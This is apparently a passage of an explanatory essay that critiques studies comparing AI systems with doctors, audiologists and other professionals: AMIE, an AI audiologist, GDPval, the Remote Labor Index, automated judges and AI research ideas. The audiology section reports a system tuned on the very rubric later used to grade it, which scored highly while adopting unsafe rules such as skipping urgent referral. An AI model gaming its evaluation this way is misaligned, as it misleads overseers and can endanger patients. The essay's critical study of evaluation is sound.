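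| Patient questionnaire from the UK's General Medical Council | Politeness, listening, confidence in the doctor and similar qualities | Actors |

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 items. The two did not differ significantly on whether they correctly recommended an in-person visit or whether they avoided inventing information. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 items. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to few conversations.

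Those counts make the result sound more varied than it was. On five of the 32 items, specialists rated the same explanation to the patient, for accuracy, clarity, structure, comprehensiveness and professionalism. A specialist who liked AMIE's long, orderly messages would tend to rate it higher on several of these at once.

### Was AMIE better at diagnosis?

Tu and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy by checking whether the correct answer came first on the list, then whether it was in the first two places, and so on up to ten. The three specialists decided by majority vote whether a diagnosis was correct, and they accepted one that was closely related to the right answer. AMIE was significantly more accurate at every cutoff, and its lead was also significant when only an exact match counted.

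The later places on the list favoured AMIE, because it always gave ten diagnoses and the doctors gave an average of 5.4. List length can't explain why AMIE also did better on the first diagnosis. However, when the team had another language model mark the lists, AMIE's lead was significant only if at least the first four places were counted, and some of the doctors had stopped at three. The specialists' verdict deserves more weight, but AMIE's advantage in putting the right diagnosis first is less certain than its advantage in writing a complete list.

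Most of the scenarios also described someone with a disease, whereas primary care doctors spend much of their time ruling disease out. Only ten scenarios were mainly about patients with no new condition of concern. AMIE did somewhat better than the doctors on these too, but the difference was not statistically significant. It had no advantage in the 15 scenarios from urology, obstetrics and gynaecology.

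The specialists appear to have agreed with each other unusually well. The supplement reports kappas between 0.51 and 0.91, with 31 of the 32 above 0.6. They can't be compared with the kappa of about 0.18 for the meningitis judges, partly because the team turned each specialist's ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on whether AMIE had done *at least as well* as the doctor, so a tie counted the same as a clear win.

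The second is the formula. The team used Randolph's version of kappa, which always sets chance agreement between two options at 50%, however often the judges choose each one:

kappa = (observed agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

For the same level of agreement, Randolph's kappa is the same whether the judges approve half the answers or nearly all of them, while Cohen's can fall close to zero in the second case. According to the supplement, the team chose Randolph's because negative verdicts were rare on several items. The choice is reasonable, but a high value shows only that the specialists usually gave the same verdict, not that they could pick out the consultations in which AMIE had done worse.

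### Does typing handicap doctors?

Doctors normally hear a patient's voice and often also see the patient. In this study they had to type, and they were compared with a program designed to converse in text. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath had made the same objection to the forum study in the Science Media Centre's round-up, saying that text is the natural medium for a language model but not for a doctor.

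Tu and colleagues acknowledge that typed chat may have put the doctors at an unfair disadvantage, since doctors are more used to consulting by telephone or video and the chat lacked voice and visual cues. They chose it because most people use language models this way and it put AMIE and the doctors under the same conditions. The doctors had two practice sessions, which Tu and colleagues do not count as proper training. The team warns against treating the study as representative of ordinary medicine, or even of ordinary remote consultations.

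In another experiment, the team asked AMIE to make diagnoses from the transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It did about as well as it had with its own transcripts, and better than the doctors who had held the conversations. Patients also wrote a similar number of words to AMIE and to the doctors. It seems, then, that the doctors collected enough information by typing and that AMIE made better use of it. An automated grader scored this experiment, so the evidence is weaker than the specialists' ratings, but it counts against typing as the main reason for the gap in diagnosis.

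The objection applies much more strongly to the ratings for empathy and communication. In person, a doctor can show concern with a pause or a look, but in a typed chat the doctor has to put it into words within the time limit. AMIE wrote considerably more than the doctors did. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the length and structure of its messages may explain part of its lead in empathy, since they could suggest that it had spent more time on the patient. They add in the supplement that AMIE's style differed notably from the doctors', which limited how far the study could be blinded in practice.

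Style and substance are hard to separate in a consultation printed in the supplement. The patient is a 45-year-old smoker who had pressure in his chest and a heavy left arm two hours earlier, and now feels well. The doctor asks brief questions, says the problem needs to be escalated, and tells him to go to the nearest emergency room if the pain comes back. AMIE asks about his family history, which includes a father who had a heart attack in his fifties. It explains why the symptoms could still be serious and tells him to be seen in person immediately. Both put a dangerous heart condition first on their lists of possible diagnoses. AMIE's messages are longer and kinder, but its advice is also safer, so a specialist could have preferred its consultation for either reason.

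The text format may also have helped AMIE because the actors wrote fluently. AMIE's accuracy fell noticeably in a simulation where another language model played patients with poor English. A doctor seeing such patients in person could point, gesture or call an interpreter.

### Later visits, photographs and test results

Google's researchers extended the test in two ways, and have since tried AMIE with real patients. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE and 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases with repeat visits, where they had to adjust the treatment as the illness changed. Specialists judged the plans partly by how well they followed published clinical guidelines. The specialists rated AMIE's management at least as good as the doctors' overall, and its treatments and tests as more precise. Guidelines give judges a firmer standard than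 their own preferences, but AMIE had been set up to look them up, which is easier for a program than for a doctor during a conversation.

In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab and colleagues let patients send skin photographs, electrocardiograms and medical documents during the chat. Over 105 cases, specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 7 of 9 items about handling this material and on 29 of 32 other items. Both studies widen the range of medical tasks tested, but they still used actors and a typed chat, so they don't show whether the doctors would have done better in person.

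### An audiologist trained on the marking scheme

Audiologists diagnose and treat problems with hearing and balance. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), an AI system and 17 practising audiologists held typed consultations with the same simulated patients, in Chinese or English. A language model played the patients, using cases from published teaching material. Four audiologists judged the consultations blind. Some had also produced consultations, but none rated their own.

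Two judges scored each consultation on a 21-item rubric covering history-taking, communication, and diagnosis and treatment. The AI system averaged 4.30 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the human audiologists, and scored higher in all 58 cases.

Individual judges were slightly less unanimous than that suggests. In 115 comparisons, the same judge rated both the AI's consultation and the audiologist's, scoring the AI higher in 107, lower in 5, and the same in 3. Averaging two judges' scores hid the eight exceptions, much as majority voting had raised MYCIN's score in 1976. The judges' agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.57 for one judge and 0.73 for the average of two. One judge, who rated only Chinese consultations, put the AI 2.34 points ahead, but the lead stayed above one point whichever judge the team left out.

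The more serious difficulty is how the team built the system. They started with GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and left it unchanged. The system practised twice on each of 73 training cases, none of which appeared in the final test. After each attempt, another language model scored the transcript and wrote lessons. A program turned these into rules and kept the ones that seemed to raise the score. The system consulted the resulting 19 rules during the final test.

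The practice scores came from the same 21-item rubric that the human judges later used, with the same descriptions of what each score required. The system had therefore received feedback based on this rubric in 146 practice consultations. The human audiologists never saw the rubric and knew only that they should conduct a full consultation as they would at work.

This matters because a rubric only partly describes good work. A student who has practised on the marking scheme learns which parts of the job earn marks, and can beat a better-qualified student who hasn't seen it. Blinding the judges does not help, because they use the same scheme and may reward the practice even if they score every answer fairly.

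The largest gap in the audiology study, 1.92 points out of 5, was on an item called "enabling behavior". To get full marks, a consultation had to include a written summary, a plan for trying a hearing device, tips for communication and a date to check progress. Sound advice with no written summary, follow-up plan or concrete steps would get 1. In a clinic, an audiologist might hand the patient a leaflet or book the next appointment at the desk, and would have no reason to type all this into a chat.

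The team's comparison of different versions of the system also supports this. Without the rules, GPT-5 scored more than 4.5 out of 5 for interpreting hearing tests and for clinical reasoning. The rules mainly improved how it asked about patients' concerns, explained things and responded to emotions. An automated grader produced these scores using the same rubric. Human judges did not rate the version without the rules, so the study can't show how much of the system's lead over the audiologists GPT-5 would have had without them.

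Li and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and say that blinding does not resolve it. The team could have reduced it by giving the audiologists the rubric beforehand, or by asking a separate panel to judge the same transcripts by criteria not used to build the system. AMIE's training overlapped less with its evaluation. The critic in its simulated consultations gave feedback on empathy and professionalism, which the specialists and actors later rated, but the test scenarios came with outside answer keys.

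The audiology result still has some value despite the overlap, because the rubric drew on published guidance and many of its items describe things patients need. Both judges marked the advice on urgent or further care as inappropriate in 17 of the human consultations and only one of the AI's. That could reflect a real difference in safety, or the AI could have learned to mention referral every time because it was on the rubric. Four of the paper's seven authors are employees or interns at Orka Labs, which makes hearing technology, and this is another reason to want an independent panel.

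The rules are the clearest evidence that a system can score highly without giving good care. The team published all 19 and found several that a clinician would need to rewrite before anyone used the system with patients. One limits questions about the patient's history to two turns, although another requires a full history over several. A third bars the system from sending a patient with sudden symptoms back for urgent care if a specialist has already seen them, even if the symptoms have since got worse. A patient whose hearing has not fully recovered after sudden loss may still need steroid injections into the ear weeks later, and could miss them by following that advice.

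## GDPval and the work of 44 occupations

In September 2025 OpenAI published *GDPval*, a comparison of AI models with people in 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to film editors and concierges. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from people who do these jobs. For 220 of the tasks, they asked other professionals to compare the models' work with a person's.

### Choosing the jobs and writing the tasks

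GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), such as manufacturing, finance and government. From each sector it includes up to five mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the highest total wages. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks people do in each job. A language model, GPT-4o, labelled every task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

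GDPval covers only part of each job. It contains no physical work, so the tasks for registered nurses involve producing documents rather than examining patients. It also excludes tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software, handling personal data or drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge. The 220 judged tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that the paper counts.

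The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each expert wrote a request based on work from their job, attached any files it required, and supplied the finished work, which the paper calls the deliverable. At least three reviewers then checked each task and sent it back for changes. One of them came from the same occupation and confirmed that a colleague could do the task with the information provided. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

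The human baseline for each task is therefore one deliverable, made by the person who wrote the request. That person knew exactly what the request meant and had probably done something similar before, which is an advantage over a colleague seeing it for the first time. A second professional's attempt at each task would have shown how large this advantage was and how often an equally good colleague would have beaten the original.

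### A manual for golf club concierges

The team's *GDPval* conference poster includes one request in full. The worker is a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. A second membership, called the hale club, lets new and prospective members stay at the club while they buy or build a home there, and the concierges manage the bookings. The request is for a PDF manual with screenshots that takes a concierge through each step of making a reservation. It should carry the club's branding and work on screen and in print.

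The request comes with two files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots. Somebody has already worked out how the booking system works and taken the screenshots, so the remaining work is to order the steps, match each screenshot to its step and lay the pages out well.

A judge comparing two of these manuals has to weigh several qualities that can't be measured on a single scale. One manual might skip a step that a new concierge would need, while the other includes every step but has screenshots too small to read. A concierge would know which fault causes more trouble at the front desk, so OpenAI recruited judges from each occupation.

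### Three outputs and three judges

The 2025 study tested seven models, each of which produced three deliverables for each of the 220 tasks. Three judges compared each deliverable with the human one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The judges saw the request, its files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables and explained their choice in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average.

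No author of the paper judged the work or supplied any of the human deliverables, whereas authors served as judges in the Boston emergency room study and the Reddit study. However, OpenAI was testing its own models and paid the judges, though their pay did not depend on the results. A competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored highest, which makes it less likely that the judges favoured OpenAI.

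The judges rated Claude Opus 4.1's deliverable as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which contradicts that figure. They changed the phrase to "just under half" in a revised version.

The weaker models did much worse, with reported win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3, 29.1% for o4-mini and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. Like the medical student's low score in the MYCIN study, this ordering shows that the judges could recognise weaker work.

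The poster puts the "parity line" for a model's wins plus ties at 50%, but two equally good producers would both score above 50% on that measure. If they tied in 10% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would have 45% wins and 10% ties, or 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so it was somewhat more than 2.4 points short of parity with the professionals.

Newer models have gone well past parity. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an independent review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting had reached 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). The gap between the two models is three points if ties count as successes and ten points on wins alone. Epoch AI charts wins alone by default for this benchmark and offers wins plus ties as an option.

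OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports the highest scores against human work. Counting ties, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. The method behind these scores is less clear than the method in the original paper. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has not stated how many judges it used in its later rounds. A score against human work also does not prove that the judges were human.

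Some tasks may also have become easier with time. About 5% of all the tasks assume a date that has now passed, according to Brand and Burnham. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can search the web in 2026 can look up what happened. This could have added a few points at most, far less than the rise since the original paper.

Scores in the original paper also varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint presentations, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text. These low plain-text scores are odd for language models, and may be partly due to different occupations producing different files. Judges also said they liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, which cannot earn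 a model credit in plain text.

### Clues that gave the models away

Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The team removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. The judges also knew the project's purpose and so, unlike MYCIN's judges in 1979, could expect AI work among the files.

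Formatting faults may have been a bigger clue than punctuation. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. A judge who had seen a few of these files could have recognised the next as machine-made. The judge would also have had good reason to mark it down for the errors, so prejudice against a machine and a fair verdict on its work would have looked the same in the results.

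The Boston team dealt with this problem by reducing every answer to a plain list of diagnoses. Normalising style in this way would not have worked for GDPval, because the layout is part of what the customer asked for. Converting the concierge manuals to plain text, for example, would have removed part of the work the judges were comparing.

The paper reports no blinding check, so we don't know how often the judges knew the source of a deliverable or whether this helped or hurt the models. A check would have been easy to add, because the judges already spent over an hour on each comparison and could have guessed which deliverable was the person's in a few more seconds.

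Some of GPT-5's faults were easy to fix. When the team told it to check an image of each page before submitting, the black squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell from 86% to 64%. Together with changes to GPT-5's tools, including a step that picked the best of four attempts, this raised its win rate by five percentage points. A win rate therefore depends on the model's setup, and the 2025 figures probably understate what those models could have done.

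### What 71% agreement means

Two judges who compared the same pair of deliverables agreed 71% of the time (70.8% before rounding). Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the judge preferred the model, 0 if the judge preferred the person and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated

agreement = 1 − |first judge's score − second judge's score|

A pair of judges scores 1 if they choose the same deliverable, 0 if they choose opposite ones, and 0.5 if one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. The 71% therefore includes some half-agreements.

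Judges who voted at random would also agree fairly often. Suppose each judge prefers the model 40% of the time, declares a tie 10% of the time and prefers the person 50% of the time, without looking at the work. The average difference between two such judges comes from three kinds of mismatch:

| One judge's verdict | The other's | How often | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model better | Person better | 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
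| Model better | Tie | 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Person better | Tie | 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.49, so the random judges would agree 51% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.40. The real judges were clearly responding to the work, and they agreed more than MYCIN's meningitis judges did, but they often reached different verdicts.

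Even 0.40 is probably too high. The 70.8% agreement is an average over all the models, including weak ones that nearly always lost. If judges prefer GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, they will agree more than 70% of the time by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weaker models, which they attribute to such work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. They argue that kappa is less suitable here because the scores have an order, although weighted kappa exists for such scores. Disagreement of this size also pulls win rates towards the middle.

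### How bad were GPT-5's losses?

A losing deliverable may be dangerous or almost as good as the winner. To find out which, the team asked other experts in the same occupation to sort losing deliverables from GPT-5 into four categories. The last column converts their answers into shares of all GPT-5's deliverables, assuming GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons. If some of those losses were actually ties, the true shares are lower.

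| Category | Share of losses | Share of all deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% | about 2% |
| Bad: not fit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% | about 16% |
| Acceptable, but the person's was better | about 48% | about 29% |
| The model's was actually better | about 23% | about 14% |

The second expert considered roughly seven in ten of GPT-5's losses usable. If its winning deliverables were usable too, about 82% of its work would have been usable, twice its win rate. That assumption is untested, because the team did not ask anyone to rate the winning deliverables this way.

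In the last row, the second expert overruled the first and preferred the model in 23% of the ratings. This doesn't mean GPT-5 deserved a higher score, because experts would also have overturned some of its wins on a second look. Patwardhan and colleagues say the 23% roughly matches the ordinary level of disagreement between judges.

At a catastrophic rate of 2%, an office that gave GPT-5 one such task every working day would receive a dangerous answer about every ten weeks. Nobody rated the human deliverables for severity, so whether a professional would do better is unknown. A lawyer with 14 years' experience presumably recommends fraud less than 2% of the time, but experienced professionals do make serious mistakes, and the same experts could have checked the human work for such mistakes with little extra effort.

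### Shorter instructions

Judges rated 89% of the 220 requests as well specified, meaning they gave about as much detail as a worker would normally receive. Even so, the requests include details that a worker would otherwise have to work out. The golf club's request names the two files to use and describes their contents, whereas a real manager might only mention that the new concierges keep making booking mistakes and need some written guidance.

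The team tested this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The team ran this test on an earlier version of the task set, so its scores can't be compared directly with the main results.

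The test also seems to have been harder for the model than for the professional. If the judges used the original human deliverables, as seems likely, the professional had worked with full knowledge of the task, while GPT-5 had to guess. A new employee given the short version would have struggled too, but could have asked a question. GDPval doesn't let the model ask questions or submit a second draft.

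Other benchmarks test this skill more directly. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, in which models do the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers using folders full of files from unrelated projects. In February 2026, the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The two tests also differ in tasks and scoring, so the unrelated files can explain only part of that gap.

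### Ninety times faster, or 12% faster

When GDPval appeared, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but noted that this counted only the model's running time and fees. The GDPval paper puts GPT-5 at 90 times faster on that basis. Professionals need 404 minutes on average for one of the 220 tasks, so GPT-5 must have needed about four and a half minutes.

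An employer can't use the deliverable until someone has checked it, however, and some deliverables will fail the check. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

The review time is 109 minutes, the average time a judge took to grade a task for the first time. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this gives

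4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Doing the work without AI takes 404 minutes, so the professional saves 44 minutes and is 1.12 times as fast. Calculated the same way, the cost falls from $361 to about $307 with GPT-5.

Trying a model can also take more time than it saves. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would need about 464 minutes, an hour more than without it. Trying a model that takes as long as GPT-5 saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of the time.

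Review time also limits how much a better model can save. If ties count as good enough and the other figures stay the same, GPT-5.5's 84.9% rate of wins and ties would make the professional 2.3 times as fast. A model that never lost would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because the 109 minutes of checking would remain. At that point, faster checking would help more than a better or faster model.

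Several of the formula's assumptions are debatable, and they don't all err in the same direction:

- It treats every loss as useless, although experts considered most of GPT-5's losses usable. A real worker would often correct the draft instead of starting again, so the saving could be larger.
- It assumes the reviewer always recognises a bad deliverable, although two judges often disagree about which of two is better. It also puts no price on a catastrophic mistake that gets through.
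- The judges who took 109 minutes had a professional's finished version to compare with the model's. A worker checking a model's report would have only the report.
- It ignores the time a manager spends checking a person's work, which makes the unaided professional look faster than they are.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the professional's time. A table of task statistics lists a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks, not 404 minutes. With the higher figure, the professional is about 1.24 times as fast when using GPT-5, still far below 90 times.

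The team also calculated the saving if the professional keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, and got a factor of 1.39. This calculation assumes the same average win rate for every task. A model probably succeeds easily at some tasks and hardly ever at others, and a worker who keeps retrying a task the model rarely gets right will waste hours on reviews. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a worker would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

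### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, compared AI systems with freelancers on 240 projects, most of which the freelancers had already completed. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the test. Freelancers recruited through the website Upwork sold the team samples of past work, with the client's instructions and files. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for a given set of instruments. The projects had taken a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

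Three judges compared the AI system's deliverable for each project with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as the work they had commissioned. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI system's work passed.

The judges were not blinded. Their instructions called the freelancer's deliverable the reference and asked whether the "alternative" was as good. This could have biased them against the AI systems, but it can't account for the low scores in the first round. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Of the AI deliverables, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Blinded judges would also have rejected work such as an eight-second video for a client who had ordered eight minutes. Bias could matter more as the systems improve and more of their work is borderline.

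Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this is little evidence of how well they could recognise acceptable work. When nearly everything fails, judges agree nearly all the time by chance. If each judge accepted 5% of the deliverables, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa about 0.41, much the same as for GDPval. If each accepted 3%, kappa would be about 0.04. The judges also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, compared with 109 minutes for a first grading in GDPval.

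In July 2026 the best score rose to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Part of the rise came from a better setup. The models now had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised each draft. Brand and Burnham report that in the first round the models had one hour and little relevant software.

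| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their jobs | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's? |
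| Blinded? | Yes, imperfectly | No |
| Best score in the original paper | 47.6% (wins plus ties) | 2.5% |
| Best score in 2026 | 84.9% (wins plus ties) | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% (wins plus ties) | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the model's work with a human's, so the difference between a relative and an absolute standard explains less of this gap than it might seem to. To pass the Remote Labor Index, a deliverable must be acceptable to a client and must also satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Mazeika and colleagues describe the index's automation rate as the probability of a win or tie against the human.

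The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, which current models have trouble producing and checking. Project length seems to matter less. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index were level or slightly higher for longer projects.

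A failure means something different under each standard. When GPT-5 lost on GDPval, the employer could usually still have used its work, whereas a client would usually refuse to pay for work that fails on the Remote Labor Index. The scale used by the Index's judges is unclear about a deliverable that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but good enough for the client. Few deliverables can have fit that description in 2025, but as models improve, how the judges treat such cases could change the score considerably.

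### When a model does the judging

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so developers have tried to replace them. OpenAI built an automated judge from GPT-5 that reads the request, the files, both deliverables and a list of criteria, then picks the better deliverable. It agreed with human judges 66% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. With chance agreement at 51%, the automated judge's kappa is about 0.30 and the humans' about 0.40, which makes the difference look larger.

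The automated judge also agreed less with people when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models prefer their own writing. Removing the labels can't prevent that, because the preference doesn't depend on knowing whose work it is. The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated judge could not grade them reliably, such as those that require the internet or programming languages other than Python. They recommend human judges and do not consider the automated one a full substitute.

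The Center for AI Safety had a similar experience with an automated judge that opens each file in the appropriate program. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human judges' 3.3%. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating that kind of software.

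The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did. An automated judge can therefore identify the better of two models fairly reliably while badly misjudging whether either is good enough.

GDPval-AA, which the testing company Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's 220 public tasks, uses automated judging only to rank models against each other. In the version Brand and Burnham describe, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the deliverables of two AI models, with no human deliverable involved. The results become *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The GPT-5.5 announcement had given scores against human professionals, but in July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported ratings from a second version of GDPval-AA. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494.

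These ratings predict that the judge would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time, but not how either would do against a person. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change them. If all the models shared a fault, such as inventing figures when a file is missing, comparing them with each other would not reveal it. The Remote Labor Index also publishes Elo ratings, but it fixes the human professionals at 1,000, so a reader can see that Manus, at 509, was far behind them.

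Even a clear result can be hard to interpret when the comparison includes no human work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). At that difference, the automated judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also took about half as many steps per task. Its work may have been less thorough, or it may have produced shorter documents that a professional would rate just as highly but the automated judge rated lower. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no score for either GDPval or GDPval-AA.

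A small comparison with people could settle such questions. One expert verdict on each of the 220 tasks would take about 400 hours and cost about $19,000, based on the paper's figures of 109 minutes and $86 per review.

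## Research ideas and peer reviews judged by scientists

Research proposals are harder to judge than finished work, because even an expert has to guess how the research will turn out. Reviews of scientific papers are also hard to judge, because scientists often disagree about what is wrong with a paper and how much it matters. Researchers have used expert panels to compare AI systems with people at both proposing research and reviewing papers. For the research ideas, they later tested the panel's verdict by having people carry the ideas out.

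### Rating ideas that nobody has tried

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared 49 ideas from researchers with 49 from a language model, all in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Nearly all the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model, or wording the instructions it receives. Such experiments need little computing power, and the team already planned to have some of the ideas carried out.

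The researchers recruited participants through the field's chat groups, on Twitter and at a conference. Participants needed at least one paper at a major AI conference. Forty-nine people wrote one idea each and 79 judged the ideas. Twenty-four did both, but nobody judged their own idea or one from their own institution. The writers, mostly PhD students, had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the five with the highest scores received another $1,000.

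The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that much stronger models have since replaced. It searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and dropped near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs, and the team took the top ones. Si also hand-picked a second set of 49 from the model's output, 17 of which were also in the first set.

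The team matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same one of seven topics, such as safety, coding or mathematics, so that judges' preferences for certain topics would not favor either side. All the proposals followed the same template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, experts identified the source correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI's proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human proposals' 902, which may have made them look more thorough.

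The judges wrote 298 reviews, with two to four for each idea. The table shows the average scores from 1 to 10.

| | Researchers' ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the AI | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the researchers' ideas for novelty. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. One judge wrote of a human idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." The judges' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

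The judges also disagreed a great deal. The team split each idea's judges into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas into good and bad the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% and 71.9% for papers at two AI conferences, where reviewers could see results. Agreement was probably lower for the middling ideas, which this measure leaves out.

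The novelty result can still be sound because it is an average over 49 ideas. The panel could say with some confidence that the AI ideas looked more novel as a group, but its verdict on any single idea was nearly useless.

The comparison also gave the AI many more attempts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that it tested two processes for producing and selecting ideas. The AI process sampled heavily, while the human process took a single idea from each person. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. A researcher's best idea of the year might have done better. However, a model's ability to produce 4,000 ideas at low cost is a real advantage, so the extra attempts weaken the result as evidence of creativity more than as evidence of usefulness.

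### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had participants carry out 43 of the ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from researchers. Each participant named some preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them, without being told its source. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. A new panel of 58 researchers then judged the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

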